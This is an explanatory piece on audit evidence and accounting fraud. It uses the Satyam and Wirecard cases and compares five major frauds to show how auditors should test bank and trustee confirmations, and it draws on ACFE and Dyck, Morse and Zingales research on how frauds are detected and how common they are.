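When two answers about the same money differ, an auditor should rank them by who could have written or changed each one and how it arrived, before checking whether either fits the books. The letter BNP Paribas sent directly to the auditor ranks above the one Satyam handed over, even if both carry the bank's letterhead.

Satyam could have faked the direct letter, since it sent the request and could have given a false address, as Equity Funding did. But a forger trying to prove that Satyam had ₹476.64 crore would have had little reason to confirm only ₹8.64 crore. An answer deserves more trust when it hurts the party that could have faked it.

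If a letter came through Satyam, its agreement with the company's books should not make auditors trust it more, because Satyam controlled both. Auditors who choose whichever version matches the books therefore give the forger an advantage.

The auditor should then record the mismatch as a finding, before anyone explains it away. For September 2008, Satyam's auditor could have written that HSBC and BNP Paribas had directly confirmed ₹8.64 crore of the ₹1,276 crore they supposedly held, and that the other three banks, which supposedly held ₹2,043 crore, had not replied directly.

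A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a different closing date or a deposit at another branch. The company may suggest the cause, but the bank has to confirm it. The auditor can ask BNP Paribas whether ₹8.64 crore was everything it held for Satyam, at every branch. If the bank names a second branch, that branch also has to reply to the auditor directly. Until it replies, the auditor should treat the other ₹468 crore as unconfirmed and refuse to approve accounts that depend on it.

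## Testing someone who vouches for the money: Wirecard's trustee accounts

Satyam's deposits were supposedly in its own name, so its auditors needed only an honest answer from its banks. But Wirecard, the German card-payment company, claimed by the end of 2019 to have about €1.9 billion in accounts that a trustee in Asia held for it. For years the main evidence for such money had been a letter from the trustee stating the balance.

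### What the partners and the trustee were for

When someone pays a merchant by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. Wirecard did this work itself in Europe. It said that in parts of Asia it referred merchants to three partner firms, based in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which handled the payments and shared the fees with Wirecard.

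In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to look into press accusations that much of this business was invented. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) describes how the arrangement was supposed to work. In simplified form, with made-up amounts:

1. A merchant takes €1,000 in card payments through a partner and pays €60 in fees.
2. Wirecard records the whole €60 as sales, and the partner's commission of €20 as a cost.
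3. The partner owes Wirecard the remaining €40.
4. The partner pays the €40 to a trustee, who keeps it as security.

The security was meant to back Wirecard's promise to cover the partners' losses, for example when cardholders got their money back from a merchant. Real businesses make arrangements like this. But it put two parties between an auditor and the bank, with the partner reporting the sales and the trustee reporting the cash.

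### A ledger copied from a letter

An auditor looking at this business for 2016 to 2018 would have found plenty of documents, and they mostly agreed:

| Record | Who supplied it | What was missing behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and price lists | Wirecard and the partners | Signatures, on some copies |
| Quarterly statements of fees | The partners, by email | Data on individual card payments |
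| Letters confirming what the partners owed | The partners | The same data |
| Screenshots of payment volumes, with minutes of meetings | Wirecard, partly from the partners' systems | Access to those systems |
| Letters confirming the cash | The trustee | Statements from the bank |

KPMG found no difference between the trustee's letters and Wirecard's ledger, and it also found the reason. Each quarter the trustee confirmed one total, and Wirecard's accountants made a single entry to bring the ledger up to that total instead of recording the partners' payments one by one. Comparing the ledger with the letter could therefore only catch typing mistakes.

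Wirecard's books showed the partners paying about €1 billion into the trustee accounts over the three years and €85 million into accounts at Wirecard Bank. KPMG could trace the €85 million to bank statements, though Wirecard owned that bank. KPMG had no bank statements for the €1 billion.

In 2018 Wirecard also gave two of the partners unsecured credit lines worth €250 million, and KPMG saw no organized review of whether they could repay the money. A company that lends to its debtors may get its own money back as "payment", as ZZZZ Best did, so even a real payment from a partner would have been weak evidence of a sale.

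### Warnings from Singapore and London

Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, published accusations against Wirecard in 2016. Later, a better-placed witness, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, passed internal documents to the Financial Times. The newspaper began publishing stories about backdated contracts and circular payments on January 30, 2019.

The newspaper then reported on the partners. According to articles that KPMG quotes, an internal spreadsheet showed that the three partners had brought in 95% of Wirecard's 2016 profit before interest, tax and depreciation. One of them, in Dubai, had handled €4.2 billion of payments and produced €173 million of that profit, or about 4 cents per euro. The rest of Wirecard's business handled roughly €60 billion and made about €132 million, or 0.2 cents per euro. Some merchants pay high fees because their customers often demand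 refunds, but a profit per euro nearly 20 times that of the rest of the business was reason enough to visit some of the partner's merchants.

The Financial Times more or less did that. It had the names of 34 supposed customers of the Dubai partner and tried to contact them. Eight had shut down by the time their names appeared beside payments in 2017, and another 15 told the paper they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels, each covering hundreds of real merchants.

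Singapore's police searched Wirecard's offices there in February 2019. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, acted against the company's critics. That month it imposed a two-month ban on new bets against Wirecard's shares, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers.

BaFin had some reason to be wary of short sellers, who gain from frightening other investors whether or not the story is true. But their motive had no bearing on whether 34 companies were customers of a firm in Dubai, which anyone could check by asking the companies. After the collapse, the European Union's markets authority, ESMA, reviewed how the German supervisors had handled the case and criticized BaFin's independence and market monitoring in its *Fast track peer review report*.

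### What KPMG asked for

KPMG worked from the end of October 2019 to late April 2020. It told Wirecard's board that it would apply a stricter standard than an ordinary audit and trace payments to their origin. The table shows what happened.

| KPMG's request | What it got |
|---|---|
| Data on individual card payments, 2016–2018 | None |
| The partners' contracts with merchants | None |
| The real companies behind the 34 names, 2016–2018 | None, but a list of 33 companies for 2019 |
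| Bank statements or bank letters for the trustee accounts, 2016–2018 | None |
| Evidence that Wirecard had checked the trustees' reliability | None |
| Replies from the central offices of the trustee's new banks | None by the end of the work |
| A final signed statement from Wirecard's management | None |

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partners' sales in those years existed. It called this an obstacle to the investigation and blamed mainly the partners' unwillingness to cooperate, but also poor organization at Wirecard.

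Wirecard had told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. On April 23, four days before the date on the report, Wirecard's auditor sent KPMG minutes of those meetings. The auditor may simply have kept papers that Wirecard had lost. Somebody should still have asked for the emails that the minutes first came with, but KPMG had no time to do so. It did not check whether anything it received after April 16 was genuine.

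KPMG found 32 of the 33 companies on the list for 2019 in public registers, which was more reassuring than it should have been. The registers showed that those companies existed, but not that they had ever paid Wirecard a fee. Similarly, Cuba's milk importer was real, but that didn't show it had bought Parmalat's powder.

KPMG also received more than 200 million records of card payments for December 2019 from a platform that Wirecard by then ran itself. The totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. In earlier years, Wirecard's staff had reportedly accepted differences of up to 5%. KPMG said it had so far seen nothing that cast serious doubt on the data, but stressed that the work was unfinished.

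The size of the file was very little evidence that the records were genuine, because a program can write 200 million lines about as easily as 200. KPMG still planned to match the records with payments into the trustee accounts and to ask merchants, some of them picked at random, whether the payments had happened. Either check could have exposed false records.

### The new trustee in Manila

The first trustee, in Singapore, ended its work for Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019, the quarter in which KPMG was appointed. Wirecard told KPMG that the trustee then stopped answering questions, and gave this as its reason for having no bank statements for earlier years.

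In December 2019, Wirecard told the Financial Times that the trustee accounts were in its own name and that it could use the money at any time. That is hard to reconcile with the reason given, because an account holder can ask its bank for old statements without anyone's help. If the accounts were in the trustee's name, what Wirecard told the newspaper was false.

A law firm in the Philippines took over as trustee on the first trustee's recommendation, and the money supposedly moved to two banks there. KPMG asked how Wirecard had checked the firm and got no answer. The management board's decision to appoint the firm was dated February 20, 2020, about three months after it took over. Wirecard also had no new written contract with the firm.

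KPMG then collected the following evidence about the new accounts:

- **Bank statements.** Electronic copies arrived on February 19 and March 5. They named the trustee as account holder and did not mention Wirecard.
- **A visit.** On March 4 KPMG's staff went to the banks, and an employee at a branch of one of them said that it held the money for Wirecard.
- **Bank letters.** Wirecard's auditor gave KPMG scans of letters from the two banks, dated March 16 and 17, that named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money.

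All of it agreed, except that for both accounts at one of the banks, the letter gave a balance €1,000 lower than the statement. KPMG was told that the trustee had opened each account with €1,000 of its own money, and that the bank had left this out when reporting what it held for Wirecard.

Both banks later said the documents were false, even though the explanation is a good one and makes the letters look more genuine, since a forger copying figures from one page to another would have made them match. Careless forgers could have made the mismatch by mistake and had friends think of an excuse, or careful forgers could have made it on purpose. An auditor could not have told which by reasoning alone. As with Satyam's second branch, the auditor needed to get the explanation from the bank.

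In the statements for the other bank, the two opening deposits of €1,000 were dated December 1, 2019, a Sunday, and this apparently went unexplained. Some branches in Manila do open on Sundays, so the date proves nothing, but it would have been worth asking the bank's head office about.

Before relying on the letters, KPMG wanted replies sent directly to it by the banks' "neutral offices", its term for the departments that normally answer such questions. KPMG was told that the banks could not provide these in time because of the coronavirus, so it wrote that it could not yet judge how reliable the letters were.

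### How a failed check became good news

Wirecard received KPMG's report in the early hours of April 28, 2020. At 7:52 that morning it announced, in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), that KPMG had not found "incriminating evidence for the public allegations of balance sheet forgery". The NZ Herald reported that Markus Braun, the chief executive, told journalists there was "not any reason to have even the faintest doubts over account balances".

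The first statement may have been literally true, because KPMG had not seen the documents that would have contained such evidence. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and claimed that the partners' sales for 2016 to 2018 "have been verified" by the standard of an annual audit. It listed the contracts, invoices and balance letters that KPMG had received, all of which KPMG had called insufficient.

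KPMG made this easier by writing a long, careful account of what it could not conclude. A sentence near the top such as "We asked for bank statements for about €1 billion and received none" would have served a hurried reader better.

### The payment that never arrived

Wirecard's auditor was EY, formed in a 1989 merger that included Ernst & Whinney. EY had accepted letters from the trustee in Singapore for the earlier years. After Wirecard collapsed, the Financial Times reported that EY had gone more than three years without asking the Singapore bank directly about the accounts.

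EY's audit of the 2019 accounts was more demanding, and it ended like this:

- March 2020: EY received the letters from the two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI).
- Spring: EY asked for proof that the money could move. It wanted a test payment from the Philippine accounts to Germany, reportedly of €440 million in four equal parts. The money did not come.
- Mid-June: The two banks told EY that the letters were false and that Wirecard was not their customer.
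- June 18: Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of everything the company said it owned.
- June 19: Braun resigned.
- June 21: The governor of the Philippine central bank said that, on first findings, none of the money had entered the country.
- June 22: Wirecard, then one of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index, announced that the €1.9 billion was missing, as ESMA recounts.
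- June 25: Wirecard filed for insolvency.

The banks' denials could in principle have been false, since a bank that had lost €1.9 billion might want to hide it. But nobody controlled all the evidence that the money was missing. The two banks were competitors, the central bank had its own information about money entering the country, and the test payment had failed. Euros that a Philippine bank holds for a customer also normally sit in an account at a bank in Europe, so that bank's records offered another check.

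EY said afterward that it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even a very thorough audit may miss one. That is a fair description of the letters of March 2020, but it does not explain why EY apparently did not write to the Singapore bank in earlier years, when it could have.

### Braun's defense and the court cases

The trial of Braun and two other former managers opened in Munich in December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing billions in sales through the three partners. Braun says he is innocent. He says the partners' business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who disappeared in 2020, stole the profits without Braun's knowledge.

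Some evidence supports Braun's account. Some money from the partners did reach Wirecard Bank. People also stole from Wirecard, though far less than Braun describes, and in 2023 a Singapore court jailed two former employees for helping to take money from its Asian companies. Braun had also put most of his fortune into Wirecard shares, which became worthless. A man who believed in the business would do that, but a chief executive who knew it was false could hardly have sold his shares without starting a panic.

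If Braun is right that the partners handled billions in card payments and the profits were stolen, there should be merchants who paid the fees, card networks that passed on the payments, and bank accounts that received the profits before the theft. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called Braun's account speculation and said that the court had found no sign of the partner business or the theft despite extensive investigation, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Oliver Bellenhaus, another defendant, has confirmed the main points of the charges. But he is the prosecutors' chief witness and has an interest in pleasing them, so the absence of merchants and money is better evidence than his word.

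The dispute matters less to an auditor than to Braun, because the letters of March 2020 were false whether the money was stolen from the accounts or never deposited. In either case, the same questions to the banks would have shown that the letters were false.

The court has warned the defendants that if it convicts them, it may confiscate what they earned from the fraud: nearly €39 million for Braun, more than €6 million for Bellenhaus, and more than €600,000 for the former chief accountant. The trial had reached 291 days of hearings by mid-November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. Before then, the prosecutors will say what sentences they want, and Braun has asked for a full day to speak, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). About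 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

In 2020, Singapore prosecutors charged the first trustee's director with falsifying letters about money his firm supposedly held for Wirecard. Wirecard's accountants had copied those letters into the ledger.

In April 2023, Germany's audit oversight body, APAS, fined EY €500,000, fined five of its auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Germany had already tightened its audit law by then.

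Investors and Wirecard's insolvency administrator have sued EY for damages. Schirp & Partner, a law firm acting for investors, argues that EY should never have let Wirecard count the trustee accounts as cash, because the money was tied up as security. The firm has an interest in blaming EY, but KPMG had raised similar doubts in its report. KPMG also acknowledged that the accounting rules left room for judgment.

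### Why a real banker's signature was not enough

A phone call would have exposed Parmalat's forged letter, but an auditor who called the banks in Manila might have been misled further, because an employee there could have confirmed the false documents. BDO said that one of its junior officers had produced a false certificate, and BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents.

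The reliability of a bank's confirmation depends on who chooses the employee who gives it. Suppose a bank has 30,000 employees and one in a thousand, or about 30, would sign a false letter for money. A company that chooses the auditor's contact needs to find only one of those 30. If the auditor chooses the contact and the company cannot influence the choice, the chance of picking one of them is one in a thousand.

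The auditor has to choose sensibly whom to ask at the bank. A department that answers auditors for the whole bank looks up the balance in the bank's central records, and usually a second person checks the reply. Its staff have no relationship with the customer and do not know in advance which requests they will handle. But a branch employee can write whatever the customer wants on genuine bank paper without changing the bank's records.

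A false entry in those books would be a much bigger crime. If a junior officer had actually credited €1 billion to the trustee, the bank would have owed the trustee that money, and its accounts would not have balanced that evening.

### Asking for the money

Tests of someone who vouches for money differ mainly in what a cheat would need to pass them.

| Test | What a cheat needs to pass it | At Wirecard |
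|---|---|---|
| A letter from the trustee | A dishonest trustee | EY accepted these for 2016 to 2018 |
| A letter from a branch | One dishonest employee, or a scanner | EY received these in March 2020 |
| A video call | Someone to play the banker, and a room | KPMG interviewed one business partner this way |
| A visit to a branch | One dishonest employee at that branch | An employee vouched for the money on March 4 |
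| A reply from the bank's central office | A dishonest person in an office the auditor chose, or false entries in the bank's books | The banks denied the accounts in June |
| A payment on demand | The money | Nothing arrived |

A branch visit can be faked with one person behind a desk, even though flying to Manila and shaking someone's hand makes it feel like much stronger evidence than a letter. Minkow had arranged more than that when he borrowed a whole building for a weekend. A video call is even easier to fake, because the auditor cannot see what is outside the picture.

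The payment is different because acting ability does not help, but a company can still pass by using real money from somewhere else. Wirecard had a real business and real lenders. Suppose it had claimed €1.9 billion, split equally among four accounts, and an auditor had tested one account each week. Wirecard could have borrowed €475 million once and sent the same money through each account in turn. This would have been a larger version of the check kiting that Minkow had practiced as a teenager.

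An auditor can close off most of these tricks:

1. Choose the amount and the day, and give a day or two of notice. A large loan usually takes longer to arrange.
2. Test all the accounts on the same day, so that one sum cannot stand in for several.
3. Name the account that receives the money, at a bank the auditor has chosen.
4. Ask the receiving bank which account the payment came from. A payment from somewhere else is a failed test, even if the amount is right.
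5. Leave the money there for some weeks, and look for new loans from around the same date.

Wirecard could object to any such test because the money was security for the partners. According to KPMG, Wirecard would have had to put up other security if it took out too much. In 2016 it had also needed the partner's consent. An auditor can meet this objection by having the money moved to another trustee account on the same terms. The partner is then just as well protected and has no honest reason to refuse.

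The test transfer has to be large. If €1 million arrives from an account that supposedly holds €475 million, the auditor learns only that the account exists and held at least €1 million. If EY's reported €440 million had arrived, it would have shown that nearly a quarter of the cash was real, and a central reply from the bank could then have covered the rest. Transferring the full balance would be better still, and would cost little more than the transfer fee.

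Finding the full €1.9 billion in the accounts would not have shown that the partners' sales were real, because the cash could have been borrowed. Checking the sales required asking the merchants. The Financial Times had tried to do this by telephone in 2019, using a list of 34 names, and KPMG planned to do it in the spring of 2020.

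## How long each forgery lasted and what ended it

When the Financial Times contacted the Dubai partner's supposed customers in 2019, 15 companies said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard carried on until June 2020, when two Philippine banks told its auditor that Wirecard was not their customer. It filed for insolvency about ten days later. Wirecard did not control the companies or the banks, and its case shows that true answers from outsiders can have little effect for a year or end a fraud within days.

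### The five frauds side by side

The survival time in this table runs from the first false record to the public end of the fraud.

| | Equity Funding | ZZZZ Best | Parmalat | Satyam | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false entry | About 1964 | March 1985 | 1980s | 2001 | 2016 or earlier |
| First false outside document with a known date | 1972 audit: bank's reply | 1986: customer's confirmation | March 2003: bank's letter | 2007 or earlier: banks' letters | March 2020: banks' letters |
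| First warning | By 1970: lender could not find its loan in the accounts | 1986: customer's $50 credit rating | February 2003: investors' doubts | Early 2007: internal auditors' reports | 2016: short sellers' accusations |
| First direct contradiction by an independent source | March 30, 1973: bank | February 1987: size of the San Diego building | December 17, 2003: bank | 2007: banks' direct replies | 2019: supposed customers |
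| Public end | March 30, 1973 | July 3, 1987 | December 19, 2003 | January 7, 2009 | June 18, 2020 |
| Survival time | About 9 years | 2 years 4 months | At least 14 years | 7 to 8 years | At least 3½ years |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Parmalat's staff forged papers every quarter, so the letter of March 2003 was almost certainly not their first. Wirecard's dates are the least certain, because Braun says the partner business was real, the Munich court has not yet given its verdict, and the trustee's letters for 2016 to 2018 may also have been false.

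The contradictions listed are the earliest ones a checker could have seen, whether or not anyone noticed them. The date for Equity Funding could be years earlier, because Pennsylvania Life's prospectus contradicted Equity Funding's sales figures for 1966.

### Where to start counting

The Equity Funding fraud lasted about nine years from its first false loans, but only three or four from its first false policies. The longer figure shows how long a company can publish false accounts, while the shorter one is the relevant measure of how long an invented insurance policy can survive checks by reinsurers and auditors.

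The choice of starting point matters even more for Parmalat. Its fraud lasted at least 14 years counting from when it first sold worthless assets to its own offshore companies, but four or five counting from the creation of Bonlat in 1999. The forged letter from Bank of America lasted nine months. Satyam's fraud lasted seven or eight years, or about five or six counting from the start of the false invoices.

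The forged bank documents did not last long at three of the companies. The letters from Manila lasted three months, and Equity Funding's reply from the false Chicago branch lasted a few months at most. This doesn't show that forged bank letters are a weak kind of forgery, because these companies produced them late, when auditors were asking harder questions and money was short, and the companies might have collapsed soon anyway. Satyam's forged letters lasted well over a year, even though its auditors also had true answers from some of the same banks. How long a forgery lasts probably depends more on how hard people are checking than on the forger's skill.

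Two studies can also give different lengths for the same fraud, without either being mistaken, if they choose different end dates. Parmalat failed to repay its bonds on December 8, its founder's son admitted privately the next day that the cash was missing, and investors learned of the false account on December 19. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014) collected 1,099 SEC cases by hand to look for biases in four databases that researchers commonly use. Their paper, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, notes that investors usually learn of misconduct through a complex sequence of events like Parmalat's.

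### Suspicion, proof and the end

In these five cases, one party usually raised suspicion, another proved the fraud, and a third forced the company to stop. A whistleblower, newspaper or auditor said to have "exposed" a fraud may have done any of these.

| Company | What raised suspicion | What proved the fraud | What forced the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding | A fired employee, then an analyst and a journalist | The Chicago bank and the supposed policyholders | Regulators halted trading and seized the insurer |
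| ZZZZ Best | Overcharged customers and a newspaper; in private, an informant | An inquiry by its directors, then Minkow's admissions at trial | Lenders' doubts and the inquiry |
| Parmalat | Investors and the market regulator | Bank of America | A bond it could not repay and a fund that could not pay out |
| Satyam | An anonymous email | The chairman's confession, then the banks' figures | A failed purchase, then the confession |
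| Wirecard | Short sellers, a company lawyer and a newspaper | The two Philippine banks | EY's refusal to confirm the cash |

In each case suspicion came before the fraud ended, but proof did not always. The SEC suspended trading in Equity Funding from March 28, 1973, two days before the examiners went to the bank. Garrett told a Senate subcommittee that SEC staff had concluded there was either a massive fraud or a campaign of false rumors to push down the share price. They could not tell which, but either way investors could no longer judge what the shares were worth.

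This was a sensible way to act on suspicion alone, because the SEC did not have to decide who was lying. BaFin faced a similar uncertainty over Wirecard in February 2019. It banned new bets against the shares but still let people buy them, which made sense only if the critics were wrong.

Suspicion also has to reach someone who can act on it. The New York State Insurance Department interviewed Secrist about Equity Funding's false policies on March 7, and one of its examiners wrote a memo on March 15. According to Garrett, the department's letter enclosing the memo was dated March 21 and reached the SEC on March 30. Trading had already stopped by then. The SEC had heard a vague version on March 9, but it learned the important details from a journalist.

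### Did an independent source break each forgery?

Wirecard is the clearest example of a forgery that lasted until somebody asked a source the company did not control. It collapsed within days of the banks' denial. The other cases fit this pattern less closely.

Parmalat fits less well. By the time a fax from Bank of America proved on December 17 that the account was false, Parmalat had already failed to repay its bonds and to get its money out of the Epicurum fund. The company had no cash, so it would probably have made little difference if the fax had come a few weeks later.

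Proof of the Equity Funding fraud came from both the custodian and company insiders within about a day. On March 29, three employees told the auditors what they knew. On March 30, the Chicago bank denied holding the bonds. That morning, a lawyer for First National City Bank, Equity Funding's main lender, also telephoned the SEC to pass on what a senior Equity Funding official had told the lender. Garrett's staff regarded this as the first confirmation from a high company official. The custodian's denial was the clearest evidence, but insiders had already begun to disclose the fraud.

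Overcharged credit card customers did more damage to ZZZZ Best than any other outsiders. They knew nothing about the invented repair jobs, but their complaints made banks and reporters distrust the whole company. Nobody seems to have asked an insurer whether it had paid for a repair.

Satyam does not fit this pattern well. Several of its banks had been replying directly to the auditors since 2007, apparently with the true balances, but the fraud continued until the company's chairman confessed.

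In each case somebody outside the company had the information to prove the fraud, usually long before it ended. That information mattered only if someone asked for it, believed it over the company's version, and had the power to act. Satyam's auditors believed the company's version instead. In 2019 the Financial Times asked for the information about Wirecard and believed it, but unlike an auditor, it could not refuse to sign the accounts.

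### Days to answer, years to ask

Once somebody put the right question to a custodian, things usually moved fast:

- **Equity Funding:** California officials seized the insurer on the evening of the day the examiners went to the Chicago bank. The parent company filed for bankruptcy six days later.
- **Parmalat:** Two days passed between Bank of America's fax and the public announcement, and the company was insolvent about a week after the fax.
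- **Wirecard:** The two banks denied the accounts in mid-June, and the company filed for insolvency on June 25.
- **Satyam:** The confession came first. Two of the banks then gave SEBI their own figures in writing within three days.

Auditors and others could have asked outside parties much earlier. For about three years, anyone checking Equity Funding could have telephoned its supposed policyholders, though the false bonds were only a few months old. Satyam's auditors could have asked Bank of Baroda about a false balance as early as 2001. EY reportedly went more than three years without asking Wirecard's bank in Singapore. ZZZZ Best's auditors had about a year to call an insurer.

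The delays between a bank's answer and the collapse show how quickly a bank can settle the facts, but not how quickly a trusting auditor would have accepted them. The examiners, Grant Thornton and EY all asked when many people already suspected fraud, so a denial confirmed what they feared. In a quiet year, auditors might have explained a denial away, as Satyam's auditors did when they said BNP Paribas's letter came from a different branch.

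A bank can also take longer to answer than these cases suggest, as KPMG found with Wirecard's banks in Manila.

### How typical the five are

Everyone knows about these frauds because they were large and because they failed. Both facts could make them misleading guides to frauds in general.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members' cases every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and only 5% lasted more than five years.

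Equity Funding, Parmalat and Satyam all lasted more than five years, so they would belong to that 5%. But 90% of the survey's cases involve theft or misuse of an employer's assets, usually by employees whom the employer has good reason to catch. At the five companies, people at or near the top ran the fraud and could give orders to most of the people who might have caught them.

Two of the survey's smaller groups make a better comparison. Frauds involving deliberately false company accounts made up 6% of cases and lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees. By this measure, ZZZZ Best was close to normal at 28 months, and the other four frauds lasted unusually long.

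Frauds that ACFE's members caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.1 million. Anyone who picks cases by size will therefore tend to pick long ones, as will anyone who picks famous cases, because forgers caught by an auditor in the first month rarely become famous.

Forging documents is common. Somebody had created false paper documents in 39% of the survey's cases and false electronic ones in 28%.

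### Who starts the search

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common route. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. External auditors found about 2% of the frauds.

Companies do not hire outside accountants mainly to catch padded expenses, so that last figure makes auditors look worse than it should. A better guide for large companies is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), which covers 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits by American shareholders, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that looked weak, including those that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million.

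For each remaining case they read about 800 news articles to find who first set the discovery in motion, without assuming it was the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous for her warnings.

In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself brought out the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. People outside the management started the other 152:

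| Who started the discovery | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Stock analysts accounted for most of the rest. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, journalists' share rose to 24% and auditors' fell to 7%. That fits ZZZZ Best and Wirecard, where newspapers did more than auditors to raise suspicion.

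The study probably undercounts employees who expose fraud, as it acknowledges, because an insider who secretly tips off a journalist leaves no public trace. If the Singapore lawyer who passed Wirecard's documents to the Financial Times had stayed hidden, only the newspaper would have been credited.

Both studies measure what raised suspicion, not what proved the fraud. If an employee reports a false bank balance and the auditor then gets the true figure from the bank, the case counts as a tip. So the low numbers for auditors suggest that auditors seldom send the letter that would prove the fraud until somebody gives them a reason, not that writing to banks is useless.

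Part of the explanation may be that exposing a fraud costs auditors money. In the 2009 study, half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client around the same time. When auditors missed a fraud and someone else exposed it, they lost the client only 14% to 15% of the time. Dyck and colleagues found no clear sign that exposing a fraud brought in enough new clients to make up for the loss.

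Employees had even less reason to speak. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees started the discovery in 41% of health care cases and 14% of the others. The study also found that the rewards had not attracted more baseless lawsuits in health care.

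### Estimating the frauds nobody finds

All of these numbers describe frauds that somebody caught. Counting the others sounds impossible, but Enron's collapse gave researchers a way to try.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. After Enron and Andersen collapsed, those companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were looking too. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared Andersen's former clients with large companies that had used other auditors.

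Suppose each group has 1,000 companies, 60 of which are hiding a fraud. Among Andersen's former clients, the extra attention exposes all 60. The other companies get about the usual attention, which exposes 20. The normal chance of discovery is then 20 out of 60, or one in three.

The real comparison covered frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The study gives the total number of cases and the ratio between the two groups, which together determine the separate counts below.

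| Type of misconduct | Found at 353 former Andersen clients | Found at 2,404 other companies | Estimated share normally found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, apart from clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

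Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because a suspicious new auditor is good at finding false accounts. The same auditor would probably miss something like secret price-fixing, which can also lead to a securities fraud lawsuit if the company hides it from investors. Combining the first two rows gives their main estimate, that people normally detect 33% of corporate frauds (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%).

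They then estimated how many companies were committing fraud. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If only a third of such frauds come to light, the true figure is about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. This step is open to question because it applies the detection rate for accounting problems to all securities fraud lawsuits. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47% gives about 7%. Dyck and colleagues think 47% is too high, for the price-fixing reason given earlier, but using the lower rate raises the estimate by more than a third.

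### How far to trust the estimate

One of the method's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before Enron collapsed. If they had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the share normally detected would be 50% instead of 33%. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. When they repeated the exercise for 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This is good evidence, though it relies partly on detected frauds and on statistical scores that only estimate the undetected ones.

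The other assumption is that the new attention exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which is surely too optimistic. If it exposed only 80% of them, the normal detection rate would be about 27%. Assuming full exposure makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low, so the authors call it a lower bound, but it is one only if the first assumption holds.

Some of the estimates also rest on small numbers. If auditors had exposed six frauds among Andersen's former clients instead of seven, the estimate in the first row would be 34% rather than 29%. The result also changed between drafts. In an earlier one, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

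Two lawyers, Sharman and Dowdell (2023), also criticized the study in *Fraud Study Reflects Juror Assumptions About Intent*, which they wrote partly to help lawyers who defend executives. They objected that the study treats every allegation that a company settled out of court as a real fraud, according to their law firm's summary, Lightfoot, Franklin and White's *Jack Sharman and Gabe Dowdell Discuss Battling Juror Intent Assumptions in Law360* (2023).

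The study acknowledges that its cases are allegations. Fraud requires intent, and the companies almost always settle before anyone proves it. If a quarter of the settled cases were not fraud, the estimated share of companies committing fraud would drop from 10% to about 7.5%. The one-in-three detection rate would not change if false allegations were equally common among former Andersen clients and other companies, because they would cancel out. But after Enron, lawyers may have been readier to sue former Andersen clients on thin evidence, which would make the detection rate look lower than it was.

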